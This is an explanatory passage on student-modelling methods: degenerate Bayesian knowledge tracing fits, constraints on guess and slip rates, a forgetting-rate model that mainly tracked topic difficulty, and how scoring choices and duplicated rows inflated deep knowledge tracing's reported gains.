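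### Three tests for a degenerate fit

Baker, Corbett and Aleven used one theoretical test and two empirical ones. A skill fails the theoretical test if its guess rate or slip rate is above 0.5. It fails the first empirical test if a student gets the first three answers right and the estimate of the student's knowledge ends up lower than it started, and the second if ten right answers in a row don't bring the estimate up to the mastery threshold.

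They applied the tests to an unconstrained fit, a fit with priors of the kind Beck and Chang recommended, and a fit with upper limits on the guess and slip rates.

| Share of skills that fail | Unconstrained | With priors | Bounded guess and slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess or slip above 0.5 | 75% | 76% | 0% |
| Three right answers lower the estimate | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ten right answers don't reach mastery | 23% | 23% | 5% |

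Priors made no real difference. A prior pulls unusual estimates towards typical ones, which may not help when the typical estimate is itself degenerate.

The 75% figure is less serious than it sounds because the 0.5 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A student who guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and an even higher guess rate was reasonable for the Reading Tutor because of its speech recogniser. The 23% figure is more worrying because it means that, for about 58 skills, a student who never made a mistake would still be doing problems after the tenth.

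### When right answers lower the estimate

A right answer is evidence of knowledge only if the guess rate, G, and the slip rate, S, add up to less than 1. Van de Sande points out that when they add up to more than 1, right answers lower the estimate of the student's knowledge and wrong answers raise it.

Suppose the guess rate (G) is 0.7, the slip rate (S) is 0.6, the learning rate (T) is 0.1, and the estimate starts at 0.50. Three right answers lower it to 0.43, 0.37 and then 0.33. A wrong first answer would have raised it to 0.70. Right answers stop lowering the estimate at about 0.23, which is G × T ÷ (G + S − 1), because the program still adds something for learning after every attempt.

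This explains why so many skills failed the theoretical test and so few failed the test with three right answers. A guess rate of 0.6 and a slip rate of 0.1 fail the theoretical test, but they add up to only 0.7, so right answers still raise the estimate.

Guess and slip rates that add up to less than 1 don't guarantee sensible behaviour, because a high learning rate can cancel the effect of a wrong answer. Write D for the program's doubt that the student knows the skill, 1 − P(L). After a wrong answer and the allowance for learning, the doubt becomes

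new D = (1 − T) × D × (1 − G) ÷ [(1 − D) × S + D × (1 − G)]

A wrong answer lowers the estimate only if this new doubt is greater than the old one, which requires

(1 − T) × (1 − G) > S + D × (1 − G − S)

The right-hand side is smallest when D is close to zero, where the program is almost sure that the student knows the skill. If the inequality fails even there, no wrong answer can ever lower the estimate. Setting D to zero and rearranging gives

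T < 1 − S ÷ (1 − G)

Van de Sande derived the same limit by calculating where the estimate settles after a long run of wrong answers. Because T must be above zero, the limit also keeps the sum of the guess and slip rates below 1, so it replaces the simpler rule.

If the guess and slip rates are both 0.4, for example, the learning rate has to be below one third. With a learning rate of 0.4, a wrong answer raises an estimate of 0.50 to 0.64. A skill with these values could pass all three of Baker, Corbett and Aleven's tests, none of which involves wrong answers.

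A skill that breaks this limit doesn't necessarily have a bad fit, though. Tutors explain mistakes, and a student may understand the skill perfectly after one explanation. In the projectile problems from the algebra tutor, the learning rate for repeating a method the student had just used was 0.94. With a guess rate of 0.30 and a slip rate of 0.05, the limit would be 0.93, so this skill would exceed it. A higher estimate after a wrong answer could be reasonable for a skill that students learn that quickly.

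### Fitting a yes-or-no model to gradual learning

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) proposed that degenerate fits can come from a misspecified model. If students don't learn in the way BKT assumes, the fitting software returns whichever parameters best match their answers, and those parameters may not measure what they are named for. They supported this by generating data from other models of learning and fitting BKT to it.

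Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, give a case with numbers. They used the additive factor model, in which skill grows a little with each attempt. For a single skill, the chance that a student gets the i-th problem right is

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − β + γ × i)))

Here θ is the student's ability, β is the difficulty of the skill, and γ is how much each attempt helps. In this model, the student's chance of success rises smoothly, and there is no hidden yes-or-no state for whether the student knows the skill.

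Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners with γ at 0.05 and fast learners with γ at 0.1. They set β to zero and drew abilities from a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A slow learner of average ability then has about a 12% chance of getting the first problem right and a 27% chance on the twentieth. For a fast learner of average ability, the chance rises from 13% to 50%. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to groups of 200 such students, who each did 20 problems.

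| BKT parameter | Slow learners | Fast learners | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.065 |
| Learning | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Guess | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Slip | 0.448 | 0.435 | 0.41 |

BKT describes a continuous rise in performance using only two levels. In the fitted model, students at the lower level answer 12% to 15% of questions correctly, and those at the upper level answer 55% to 59% correctly. The slip rate is the gap between the upper level and 100%, so here it measures how far the better students still are from fluency. It can't measure carelessness, because the additive factor model has no separate chance of a careless mistake.

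A slip rate this high changes how much each answer counts. In the fit for slow learners, a right answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by 0.552/0.123, or about 4.5, while a wrong answer only halves them. One right answer therefore outweighs two wrong ones, whereas one wrong answer outweighed two right ones in the worked example with a slip rate of 0.05. A student who alternates between right and wrong answers, starting with a right one, reaches the 0.95 mastery threshold after nine problems, despite getting four of them wrong. A tutor that used these parameters would end practice too early for many students.

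All three fits pass Baker, Corbett and Aleven's three tests. Their slip rates are below 0.5, right answers raise the estimate, and five right answers in a row are enough for mastery. They also satisfy van de Sande's limit. So a fit can pass all of these tests for degeneracy even though the model behind it is entirely wrong about how students learn.

These simulations show that gradual learning can inflate slip rates, but not how often it did so in the Middle School Tutor. The real students may also have departed from BKT's assumptions in other ways. For instance, if the designers had grouped two skills under one label, students who knew only one of them would have seemed to slip.

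### Bad starting values

Degenerate fits can occur even when BKT is exactly right. Shchepakin and colleagues simulated 100 classes of 300 students, each answering ten questions. The true values were 0.45 for initial knowledge, 0.3 for learning, 0.25 for guessing and 0.1 for slipping. They fitted each class by ordinary expectation-maximisation from a random starting guess. The estimates were close to the true values for 80 classes, but degenerate and far from the true values for the other 20.

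To find out whether those 20 classes were unusual, they took one class that had given good estimates and fitted it 100 times from different starting guesses. Again, 80 fits were good and 20 were bad, so the bad estimates came from the starting guesses. Badrinath and Pardos also attribute degenerate parameters to fitting methods that settle on poor local solutions, and use a neural network to generate the parameters instead.

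Bad starting values can't explain Doroudi and Brunskill's slip rates, because they used a brute-force search over the whole range of parameter values, which doesn't depend on a starting guess. A better search fixes the problem of bad starting values, but if the model is misspecified, it only finds the misleading parameters more reliably. Researchers can check which problem they have by fitting the same data from many starting points. If a sensible set of parameters has the highest likelihood, the search was the problem. If a degenerate set does, the model may be wrong, or the class may be so small that chance patterns in its answers dominate the fit.

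### Bounds and constraints

The simplest remedy is to forbid high guess and slip rates. The MATHia study that LASER Institute summarises capped the guess rate at 0.3 and the slip rate at 0.1, while van de Sande reports that Baker, Corbett and Aleven required both to be below 0.5. Under the tighter caps, a right answer always multiplies the odds of knowing the skill by at least 3, and a wrong answer always divides them by at least 7. The looser caps allow both rates to be very close to 0.5, in which case the student's answers would have almost no effect on those odds.

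Bounds on guess and slip also leave the other two parameters, initial knowledge and the learning rate, unconstrained. If the software sets both near zero, even a long run of right answers may not raise the estimate to 0.95. Problems like this could explain the 5% of skills that still failed one of Baker, Corbett and Aleven's tests after they had bounded the guess and slip rates.

Shchepakin and colleagues tried to derive constraints from what the parameters are supposed to mean, without choosing a cut-off by hand. They required that a right answer never lower the estimate and that a wrong answer never raise it, both before and after the allowance for learning. The requirement for right answers leads to the familiar rule that guess and slip must not add up to more than 1. The requirement for wrong answers leads to a minimum for initial knowledge:

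P(L₀) > (1 − G) × T ÷ (1 − G − S)

The right-hand side is the value the estimate approaches as a student keeps getting answers wrong. If the estimate started below that value, wrong answers would raise it towards that value. Since initial knowledge has to be below 1, this constraint also implies van de Sande's limit on the learning rate.

To enforce the constraints, Shchepakin and colleagues added a penalty to the step of expectation-maximisation that chooses new parameter values. The penalty grows without limit as the values approach the edge of the permitted region, and they gradually reduced its weight so that the solution could move closer to the edge if that fitted the data better. Starting from the same guesses as before, the new method gave good estimates in all the cases where the ordinary one had failed. It also had lower average errors across 100 other sets of true parameters. But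 they drew those sets only from the region that satisfies the constraints, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when the constraints are wrong.

The minimum for initial knowledge seems to be wrong in some ordinary situations. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who learn exactly as BKT assumes, with a learning rate of 0.05, guess and slip rates of 0.2, and no initial knowledge. This is a natural description of a class starting a new topic, but the constraint would require initial knowledge above 0.067. Shchepakin and colleagues exclude zero initial knowledge, mistakenly claiming that the estimate would then stay at zero forever. By their own equations, it would rise to the learning rate after the first attempt.

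The constraints also don't catch the inflated slip rates. Of the three BKT fits to gradual learners, they would reject only the one for fast learners, because its initial knowledge is too low, not because its slip rate of 0.435 is too high.

### Estimating guesses and slips from context

Baker, Corbett and Aleven preferred instead to use the circumstances of each answer to estimate whether it was a guess or a slip. A wrong answer after a long pause, for example, is less likely to be a slip, but BKT's slip rate is fixed. Their method first fits an ordinary BKT model and uses it to calculate the probability that each recorded answer was a guess or a slip. It then trains a machine-learning model to predict those probabilities from the circumstances of the answer. The predictions replace the fixed guess and slip rates, and a final step refits initial knowledge and the learning rate.

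In the 2008 study, this method predicted students' answers better than the earlier ones and produced fewer degenerate fits. Its weakness is that nobody watched the students to see which mistakes were careless. The machine-learning program is trained on slips as BKT defines them, so if BKT misclassifies partial learning as slipping, the contextual model will too.

Tests outside the program were less favourable. In *Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance*, Baker, Corbett, Gowda and colleagues (2010) found that the 2008 version of the contextual method predicted scores on paper post-tests less well than ordinary BKT. However, adding the average contextual slip rate to ordinary BKT estimates improved the predictions.

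The post-test result is hard to explain if slips are isolated accidents, but it is compatible with two other explanations. Some students may be careless everywhere, including on tests. Or the contextual slip rate may reflect incomplete understanding, which a yes-or-no model of knowledge leaves out. The second explanation would fit Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations.

The contextual method did very badly in a different subject. In *Ensembling Predictions of Student Knowledge within Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Baker, Pardos and colleagues (2011) compared nine models on the work of 76 university students who used a genetics tutor. They calculated an AUC for each student and averaged the results. The contextual method came last with 0.486, slightly worse than random guessing, while ordinary BKT scored about 0.70. The best model, at 0.703, was a version of BKT that set each student's initial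 knowledge high or low depending on whether their first answer was right. The contextual method's improvement in one tutor's logs was therefore not enough to show that it recognised slips better.

### Whether a bound repairs the model

Bounding a parameter doesn't correct a model that is wrong about how students learn. If students learn gradually but the model assumes they don't, capping the slip rate at 0.1 leaves that mismatch in place, and the software has to account for their wrong answers through the other parameters. If the fitted slip rate is then exactly 0.1, it reflects the researcher's assumption and doesn't measure how careless the students were.

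Bounds can also remove useful warnings. Shchepakin and colleagues suggest that a violated constraint may mean a question is badly designed. If students who know a skill do worse on a question than students who don't, the wording may be leading the better students to overthink it. A bounded fit would give that question acceptable parameters, so nobody would have a reason to look at it.

Still, a tutor has to decide when to stop giving practice, and bounding the parameters of a wrong model may improve that decision. With the parameters fitted to slow learners, the student who alternates between right and wrong answers reached mastery after nine problems. With a guess rate of 0.3 and a slip rate of 0.1, and initial knowledge and learning unchanged, the estimate never gets above about 0.31. A real bounded fit would change the other two parameters too, so this only illustrates how a cap on slips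 can stop a tutor from treating a half-learned skill as mastered.

Bounds also seem to do little harm to accuracy. Baker and colleagues fitted BKT to data from the genetics tutor with and without them. The average AUC was 0.697 with bounds and 0.696 without, and the correlation with post-test scores was 0.548 with bounds and 0.552 without. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions used different fitting methods and the unbounded search started from sensible values.

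The practical solution is to fit the model both with and without caps on the guess and slip rates. A tutor can run on the capped version while its designers use the uncapped one to find skills that BKT describes badly. They should also check any skill whose guess or slip rate is exactly at its cap in the capped version, because the data probably favoured a higher value.

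## A forgetting rate that did not measure forgetting

A slip rate of 0.6 is an obvious sign of trouble, but a parameter can look plausible and still not measure what its name suggests. Kostanian and Beklaryan found an example in their own model of learning. When they fitted it to the records of 25,000 students, its forgetting rates closely tracked the difficulty of the topics, as they might if people forget hard material faster. Further tests showed that the rates mostly reflected how often students got each topic wrong.

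### A model in which knowledge fades

Standard BKT has no forgetting. Kostanian and Beklaryan's model gives each student a level of mastery, k, between 0 and 1 for each topic. Practice raises it and disuse lowers it:

rate of change of k = a × (1 − k) − λ × k

Here a is the effect of current practice and λ is the topic's forgetting rate. Because of the factor 1 − k, practice adds less as the student approaches full mastery. Without practice, a is zero and mastery decays exponentially. If λ is 0.05, for example, mastery halves in about 14 units of time.

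Practising a topic at intensity p contributes w × (1 − exp(−αp)) to a, so each extra repetition adds less than the one before. Practice on one topic can also raise mastery of another. The observation model is an S-shaped curve:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(β × (k − ½) − δ)))

The slope β sets how strongly mastery affects the answers. The topic's difficulty has its own parameter, δ, separate from the forgetting rate.

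### When the forgetting rate is recoverable

Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that, for two topics, observation determines every parameter of learning and forgetting if the schedule includes a rest from both topics and, for each topic, a period when the student practises only that topic, at more than one intensity.

The proof shows how to calculate the forgetting rate, λ. Suppose a student's mastery falls from 0.80 to 0.60 during ten days of rest. Only forgetting affects mastery during that time, so λ must be ln(0.80/0.60) ÷ 10, or about 0.029 per day.

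Next, the student practises only the first topic. Since λ is now known, how fast mastery changes gives the practice effect, a. One intensity of practice isn't enough to separate w from α, because different pairs of w and α can give the same a. Doubling the intensity multiplies a by 1 + exp(−αp). If a rises by a factor of 1.6, then αp at the lower intensity is about 0.51, which lets us calculate w. Meanwhile, changes in the second topic show how much the practice transfers to it. Repeating the process with the topics swapped gives the remaining parameters.

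This assumes that someone can observe mastery itself, continuously and without error, but a real tutor sees only right and wrong answers. When Kostanian and Beklaryan added errors of 0.01 to the mastery values, the recipe's results were off by 18%. With errors of 0.02 they were off by 75%, and with 0.05 by more than thirty times the true values. Averaging over many observations would help, but the theorem doesn't give the number of answers a tutor would need.

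The proof covers only two topics. In a simulation with five, the model correctly identified which topics helped with which others, but the schedule was again designed for the purpose.

### An impressive correlation

The real data came from Junyi Academy, a non-profit online mathematics platform. Kostanian and Beklaryan grouped its exercises into 39 topics and trained the model on 17,500 of the 25,000 students, keeping the rest for checking. The rank correlation between the fitted forgetting rates and topic difficulty was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Controlling for the number of answers per topic reduced it only to 0.78.

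Two details of the set-up already made this result weaker than it looked. First, difficulty was measured as the share of wrong answers in the same logs. Kostanian and Beklaryan call it "independently measured" at one point, but elsewhere they acknowledge that the correlation is not an external validation. Second, the model counted time in interactions, not days, so a forgetting rate of 0.04 meant a loss of about 4% per interaction, whether the break between two answers lasted ten seconds or a month.

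### Four ways to challenge it

If the model had learned about forgetting, the order of the answers should matter, because forgetting appears as errors after a period without practice. For the shuffle control, Kostanian and Beklaryan randomized the order of each student's interactions, which kept the number of right and wrong answers on each topic the same, and refitted the model. The correlation was 0.829, compared with 0.845 for the same training run on the original order.

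In ordinary BKT, the simple-baseline control, the slip rate had a correlation of 0.795 with difficulty, and the guess rate had a correlation of −0.699. The slip rate is not a forgetting rate, so a high correlation with difficulty is not enough to identify one.

In another test, Kostanian and Beklaryan replaced the count of interactions with real elapsed time. They compared the fitted rates with a more relevant quantity, how steeply accuracy on each topic fell as the gap since the last practice grew. The correlation was 0.49 with timestamps and 0.504 without them, so the agreement didn't come from information about how long students had been away.

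Finally, they replaced the 39 topics' separate forgetting rates with a single shared rate. The AUC on students the model hadn't seen was still 0.655, so the separate rates had not improved the predictions. Because each topic's rate was almost the same in every training run, repeating the fit would have made the rates look more trustworthy without revealing this problem.

### How difficulty gets into the forgetting rate

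A student who keeps practising a topic eventually reaches a steady state, where the gain from practice equals the loss from forgetting. Setting a × (1 − k) equal to λ × k gives

k = a ÷ (a + λ)

The forgetting rate λ therefore affects the predicted share of right answers even when nobody takes a break. Fitting a topic with many wrong answers requires a lower predicted share, and raising λ is one way to lower it.

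The fitted forgetting rates in the Junyi data ranged from 0.031 to 0.085. If a is 0.10, steady mastery is 0.76 at the lowest rate and 0.54 at the highest. If β is also 1.4, about what Kostanian and Beklaryan found, and δ is zero, the chance of a right answer falls from 59% at the lowest rate to 51% at the highest. But keeping the forgetting rate at 0.031 and raising δ to 0.31 also gives 51%. So while the student stays in the steady state, we can't tell a topic that students forget quickly from one that is simply harder, however many answers we collect.

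Kostanian and Beklaryan describe this exchange precisely in a companion analysis. In a steady state, the starting values of the fit and any penalties on the parameters determine how the software divides the effect between λ and δ. This ambiguity resembles the one in BKT's average curve, where the guess rate and initial knowledge could offset each other.

Accuracy after a long break would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should fall further on topics that students forget quickly. The logs do show forgetting. After accounting for differences between topics, students got 75% of questions right after gaps of less than an hour and 59% after gaps of more than 30 days. Some of that fall may be because students who return within the hour differ from those who stay away for a month.

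Only 2.4% of interactions came after a gap of a day or more, and about 97% came within an hour. Kostanian and Beklaryan argue that the many short gaps overwhelm the signal from the few long ones. This needs some qualification, because an uninformative answer doesn't cancel an informative one. But if the model is slightly wrong about what happens within a session, the software can improve the overall fit by adjusting the forgetting rates to match the short gaps better, even if they then match the long gaps worse.

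### Replaying the schedule with known rates

The best evidence comes from a test in which the true forgetting rates were known, just as the true values were known in Slater and Baker's simulated classes. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, a study of how people judge time, calls this kind of test parameter recovery and notes that it tests the fitting under ideal conditions. Kostanian and Beklaryan made their test more realistic by keeping the actual practice schedules of all 25,000 students and simulating only the answers.

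In one version of this replay test, every topic had the same forgetting rate, 0.05. In the other, the rates differed but were unrelated to difficulty. In both, Kostanian and Beklaryan adjusted δ so that each topic had the same share of wrong answers as in the real logs.

| | Real answers | Simulated, identical true rates | Simulated, true rates unrelated to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of fitted rates with difficulty | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
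| Lowest fitted rate | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Median fitted rate | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Highest fitted rate | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

When the true rates were identical, the fit should have returned 0.05 for every topic. Instead, the fitted rates spanned almost the same range as those from the real data and showed most of the same correlation with difficulty. When the true rates differed, their correlation with the fitted rates was only 0.18.

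The model itself had generated the answers, so misspecification can't be the reason. Either the likelihood was too flat along the trade-off between forgetting and difficulty, or the software stopped before reaching the best values. (Kostanian and Beklaryan always trained for 25 passes through the data.) In both cases, a researcher who followed the same procedure would have reported large differences in forgetting between topics with the same forgetting rate.

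### Checking that the controls can recognise success

Controls that reject every model would be useless, so Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 students on a schedule that should make forgetting measurable. The schedule had blocks of practice on a single topic at two intensities, and rest periods with tests at the start, middle and end.

The first attempt, which used the originally planned parameter values, failed. The fitted forgetting rates had a correlation of only 0.11 with the true ones, and 0.10 after shuffling. The schedule was good, but forgetting had hardly any effect on the answers. Even a model given the true rates had an AUC only 0.0005 higher than one given the same rates assigned to the wrong topics.

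They then chose values for which knowing the true rates improved AUC by 0.018. In these simulations, the correlation between fitted and true rates, after adjusting for difficulty, was 0.40 with the answers in their original order and 0.03 after shuffling. The shuffle control can therefore detect real recovery, but only if forgetting affects the answers enough. The successful simulations used values of β from 2 to 3.5, well above the value of about 1.4 in the Junyi fit. Even then, the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073, while the true rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.20.

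These simulations also limit what the first two controls prove. In them, the fitted rates had a correlation with difficulty of 0.98 before shuffling and 0.99 after, even though the unshuffled rates did contain information about forgetting. So the result of 0.829 on the shuffled Junyi data shows that the correlation with difficulty was not evidence of forgetting, but it doesn't show that the fitted rates contained no information about forgetting. The replay test is much better evidence of whether they did.

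The simple baseline, BKT, is harder to interpret. In the successful simulations, its learning rate had a correlation of −0.59 with the true forgetting rates. Kostanian and Beklaryan treat this as a failure to reproduce those rates, but BKT doesn't model forgetting, so quick forgetting might well appear as slow learning. Difficulty explains some of the correlation, though adjusting for it with the paper's average correlations still leaves about −0.55. A parameter in a simple baseline can therefore reflect a real quantity other than the one it is named for. If the baseline matches a new model's correlation, that correlation isn't special to the new model, but the new parameter may still be meaningful.

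The study also leaves some of the Junyi results unexplained. The replay produced a correlation with difficulty of about 0.7, short of the full 0.83. It is also unclear why the fitted rates had a correlation of about 0.5 with the measured decline in accuracy even without timestamps. Perhaps accuracy falls more steeply on difficult topics. All the Junyi results come from a single split of the students into training and test groups. On two of three other data sets, the model predicted answers less well than BKT. Other models of forgetting might do better.

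### Testing other models of memory

In *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny*, Kadir (2026) tested a different model of memory by removing the part that was supposed to make it work. The model extends BKT with a weighted history of a student's last ten changes in estimated mastery. It is meant to improve predictions over long periods. The test used data from 1,694 students on ASSISTments, another online mathematics platform.

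After gaps of at least 14 days, the AUC was 0.567 with the history and 0.576 without it. After gaps of at least half an hour, the history lowered AUC by the same amount. The version without the history did better after both kinds of gap in all five training runs. The two versions were otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the memory term better than a comparison with an unrelated model would. Kadir concludes that a parameter's name does not establish what it measures.

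Zhou, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive, scalable and interpretable knowledge tracing on structured domains*, offer more direct evidence for a forgetting rate. Their model gives each student a rate, which they estimated from past answers and tested on later ones. In the Junyi data, the change in a student's performance from one answer to the next showed no clear relation to the time between them. A trend appeared when they multiplied that time by the student's fitted forgetting rate. They also found significant relations of this kind in two ASSISTments data sets.

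This is better support than a correlation with difficulty, because the test involves both elapsed time and answers the model wasn't fitted to. But a personal rate could still reflect other differences between students, such as how erratic their answers are. Repeating the test with rates fitted to shuffled answers would help rule this out. So would replaying the real schedules with the same forgetting rate for every student.

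### Designed and passive observation

The full Junyi data set that Zhou and colleagues describe has 247,606 students, about ten times as many as Kostanian and Beklaryan used. More students would add more long gaps, and so more information about forgetting, but also more of the within-session answers that dominate the fit. However many students were included, w could not be separated from α, because Kostanian and Beklaryan represented every interaction as practice of the same strength. Students who return after a month would also still not be comparable to those who return in an hour.

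They recommend scheduling real rest periods and blocks of practice on one topic, with the intensity varying by at least a factor of two. Students should also take tests before they are close to full mastery, since tests give little information about students near that level. A teacher could arrange this, but students won't do it on their own.

ALEKS, an adaptive learning system from the publisher McGraw Hill, shows how misleading passive records can be. It normally requires a score of 5 to finish a topic it classifies as unknown to the student, and a score of 3 if the classification is uncertain. In its passive records, students seemed to remember topics better after meeting the lower requirement, because ALEKS applied it to topics that were easier or that students might already have known.

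*Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues) removed this bias by assigning the requirement at random for one in ten topics that students started. It measured retention with an extra question that covered a randomly chosen topic and didn't affect the student's results. Across about 1.4 million answers to these questions, students remembered more under the higher requirement, but the advantage was mostly less than two percentage points and shrank over time.

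The design is better suited to studying mastery requirements than forgetting rates. Students take these tests after completing a certain amount of work, so the length of the gap depends partly on how fast they work. To measure forgetting, the system would also have to vary the gap at random.

ASSISTments came closer to this with a system that automatically assigns follow-up tests. *Modeling Student Retention in an Environment with Delayed Testing* (2013) analyses 287,424 data points from 6,292 students in the system's first seven months. Students who needed more than eight attempts to master a skill got only 55% of questions right a week later. Ordinary practice logs would contain such a delayed answer only if the student happened to return to the skill. The system didn't assign the number of attempts at random, though, so the result doesn't show that needing more attempts caused the forgetting.

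Even a forgetting rate from a good experiment may not apply everywhere. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, a study in cognitive science, finds that the same parameter can capture different mental processes in different tasks. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for engineers, warns that when a simple model approximates a complex system, the results depend on the inputs used in the experiment, and advises choosing inputs that cover the conditions in which people will use the model. A tutor that will schedule reviews a month apart therefore needs data from students who have waited a month between reviews.

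## Deep knowledge tracing and the dispute over how to score models

Much of the trouble with BKT and its relatives comes from parameters that don't measure what their names suggest. In 2015, Piech, Bassen and colleagues at Stanford, Khan Academy and Google replaced BKT with a neural network that has no named parameters. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* reported a 25% gain in AUC over the best earlier result on a standard set of tutoring records. Critics soon traced much of that gain to duplicated data and inconsistent scoring. Neural models have kept a smaller lead in several later comparisons, and researchers still disagree about how much that lead matters.

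### How the network works

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers forward from each answer to the next. BKT treats each skill separately, but DKT takes in a student's answers on all skills, in the order the student gave them.

With 50 skills, the input x after each answer is a list of 100 numbers. Each skill has one place for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The place that matches the student's answer holds a 1, and the rest hold 0. The network combines x with its hidden state h, the list carried forward from earlier answers:

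new h = tanh(W₁ × x + W₂ × old h + b₁)

It then calculates a prediction for every skill:

y = σ(W₃ × new h + b₂)

Each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of constants. The function tanh keeps the hidden numbers between −1 and 1, and σ keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. The output y gives the probability of a right answer on each of the 50 skills. During training, the software adjusts the weights to make students' actual next answers as probable as possible. Only the prediction for the skill in the student's next problem counts in training, because the other 49 have no answer to be compared with.

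The hidden state serves the same purpose as BKT's estimate of whether the student knows a skill, but its numbers have no assigned meaning. Piech and colleagues used a hidden state of 200 numbers. Their main results came from a more elaborate version of the network, called long short-term memory (LSTM), in which each hidden unit can hold a value for many steps until something in the input clears it.

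Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) report in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that this version has roughly 250,000 parameters for 50 skills. Each of the 200 units has four sets of weights, with 100 weights for the input, 200 for the hidden state and one constant in each set. That makes 4 × 301 × 200, or 240,800 parameters, and the predictions use another 10,050. BKT has four parameters per skill, or 200 for the same 50 skills.

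Piech and colleagues tested the network on records from Khan Academy and ASSISTments. Their simplest baseline predicted the average share of right answers on each exercise, regardless of the student.

| AUC | Exercise average | BKT | Best earlier result | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Khan Academy | 0.63 | 0.68 | none | 0.85 |

The 25% gain is the increase from 0.69 to 0.86. Piech and colleagues also simulated students working on 50 exercises covering up to five hidden concepts. The network wasn't told which concept each exercise belonged to, but it predicted the answers as well as a model given the simulation's true parameters, and its predictions could be used to sort the exercises perfectly into five groups. BKT can't do this because someone has to label the skills first.

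Piech and colleagues also had the network simulate students who practised topics either in blocks or mixed together, and the simulated students did better with blocks. Khajah and colleagues cite experiments with real learners in which mixed practice worked better. This conflict should have raised doubts about trusting the network beyond prediction, since a model can have a high AUC on existing logs and still be wrong about the effects of a different schedule.

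### Extending BKT until it caught up

Khajah and colleagues looked for patterns in the records that DKT could use and BKT couldn't. Recent answers may predict the next one better than older answers do, for instance because a student's attention comes and goes. The order in which students practise different skills may affect how much they learn. Some skills overlap, and some students do better than others across skills. In the ASSISTments data, students' average scores on the skills they had practised so far correlated at 0.39 with their scores on the next skill.

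They then gave BKT three extensions that they or other researchers had proposed earlier. The first allowed forgetting. If the chance of forgetting at each step is F, the chance of having forgotten after n steps is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, so BKT's predictions for a skill now depend on how many problems on other skills came in between. The second regrouped exercises into skills that fitted BKT's assumptions better. The third estimated each student's general ability and used it to adjust the guess and slip rates.

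| AUC | BKT with all three extensions | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| University engineering course | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish course | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the two did about equally well. Regrouping the exercises accounted for most of BKT's improvement with the simulated students, while on ASSISTments, adding forgetting alone raised BKT's score from 0.73 to 0.83.

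That forgetting parameter probably doesn't measure forgetting. Khajah and colleagues added it so that a run of recent mistakes could lower the estimate, whatever caused them. A student who is bored for ten minutes would make the same run of mistakes.

The starting value of 0.73 for ordinary BKT on ASSISTments was surprising because Piech and colleagues had reported 0.67. Khajah and colleagues suspected that the two groups had calculated AUC differently. Researchers can pool the predictions for all skills and calculate one AUC, or calculate an AUC for each skill and take the average. Piech and colleagues' published DKT code pooled the predictions, but the earlier record of 0.69 was an average across skills.

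Suppose 100 students each answer one easy problem, which 90 of them get right, and one hard problem on another skill, which 50 get right. A model predicts 0.9 for everyone on the first problem and 0.5 for everyone on the second. It has no information about any individual student, so its AUC for each skill is 0.5. Its pooled AUC is 0.74, because in most pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer is to the easy problem and the wrong answer is to the hard one. The exercise averages in Piech and colleagues' table could score above 0.6 for the same reason.

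Khajah and colleagues calculated that the scoring procedure explained 32% of the original gap between BKT and DKT on ASSISTments, and that forgetting explained another 51%. They concluded that DKT succeeded because it was flexible enough to pick up fairly simple patterns, not because it had discovered a new representation of what students know.

### One answer in several rows

*Back to the basics* (Wilson, Karklin and colleagues, 2016) reports a more basic fault in the ASSISTments result. When a problem involved several skills, the data listed the student's single answer once for each skill, and these extra rows made up about a quarter of the data. Wilson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the education company Knewton, reproduced DKT's score of 0.86 with the duplicates left in, but DKT's advantage disappeared when they removed the duplicates. Xiong and colleagues also pointed out duplicated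 rows in 2016, and *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) cites their work as evidence that the gain was smaller than first reported.

Researchers now call this kind of error label leakage, and it can happen even with clean logs. Many neural models split each question into its skills on purpose, because there is more data about each skill than about each question. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings*, give the example of 4 − 2 + 3, which involves both subtraction and addition:

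1. A student answers 4, and the log records one wrong answer.
2. The researcher's software turns this into two rows, "subtraction, wrong" and "addition, wrong".
3. The model receives the first row and has to predict the second. Rows from the same question always match, so it can simply copy the answer.

In a classroom, the model has to make its prediction before the student answers, when there is nothing to copy.

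Copying could produce a gain as large as the one Piech and colleagues reported. Suppose a model predicts a quarter of the rows perfectly by copying, and has an AUC of 0.75 on the rest. If copies are equally common among right and wrong answers, a random pair of one right and one wrong answer contains no copy with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. The model ranks all the remaining pairs correctly, so its overall AUC is 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44, or 0.86. A real network wouldn't copy perfectly, but even imperfect copying could make the score badly misleading.

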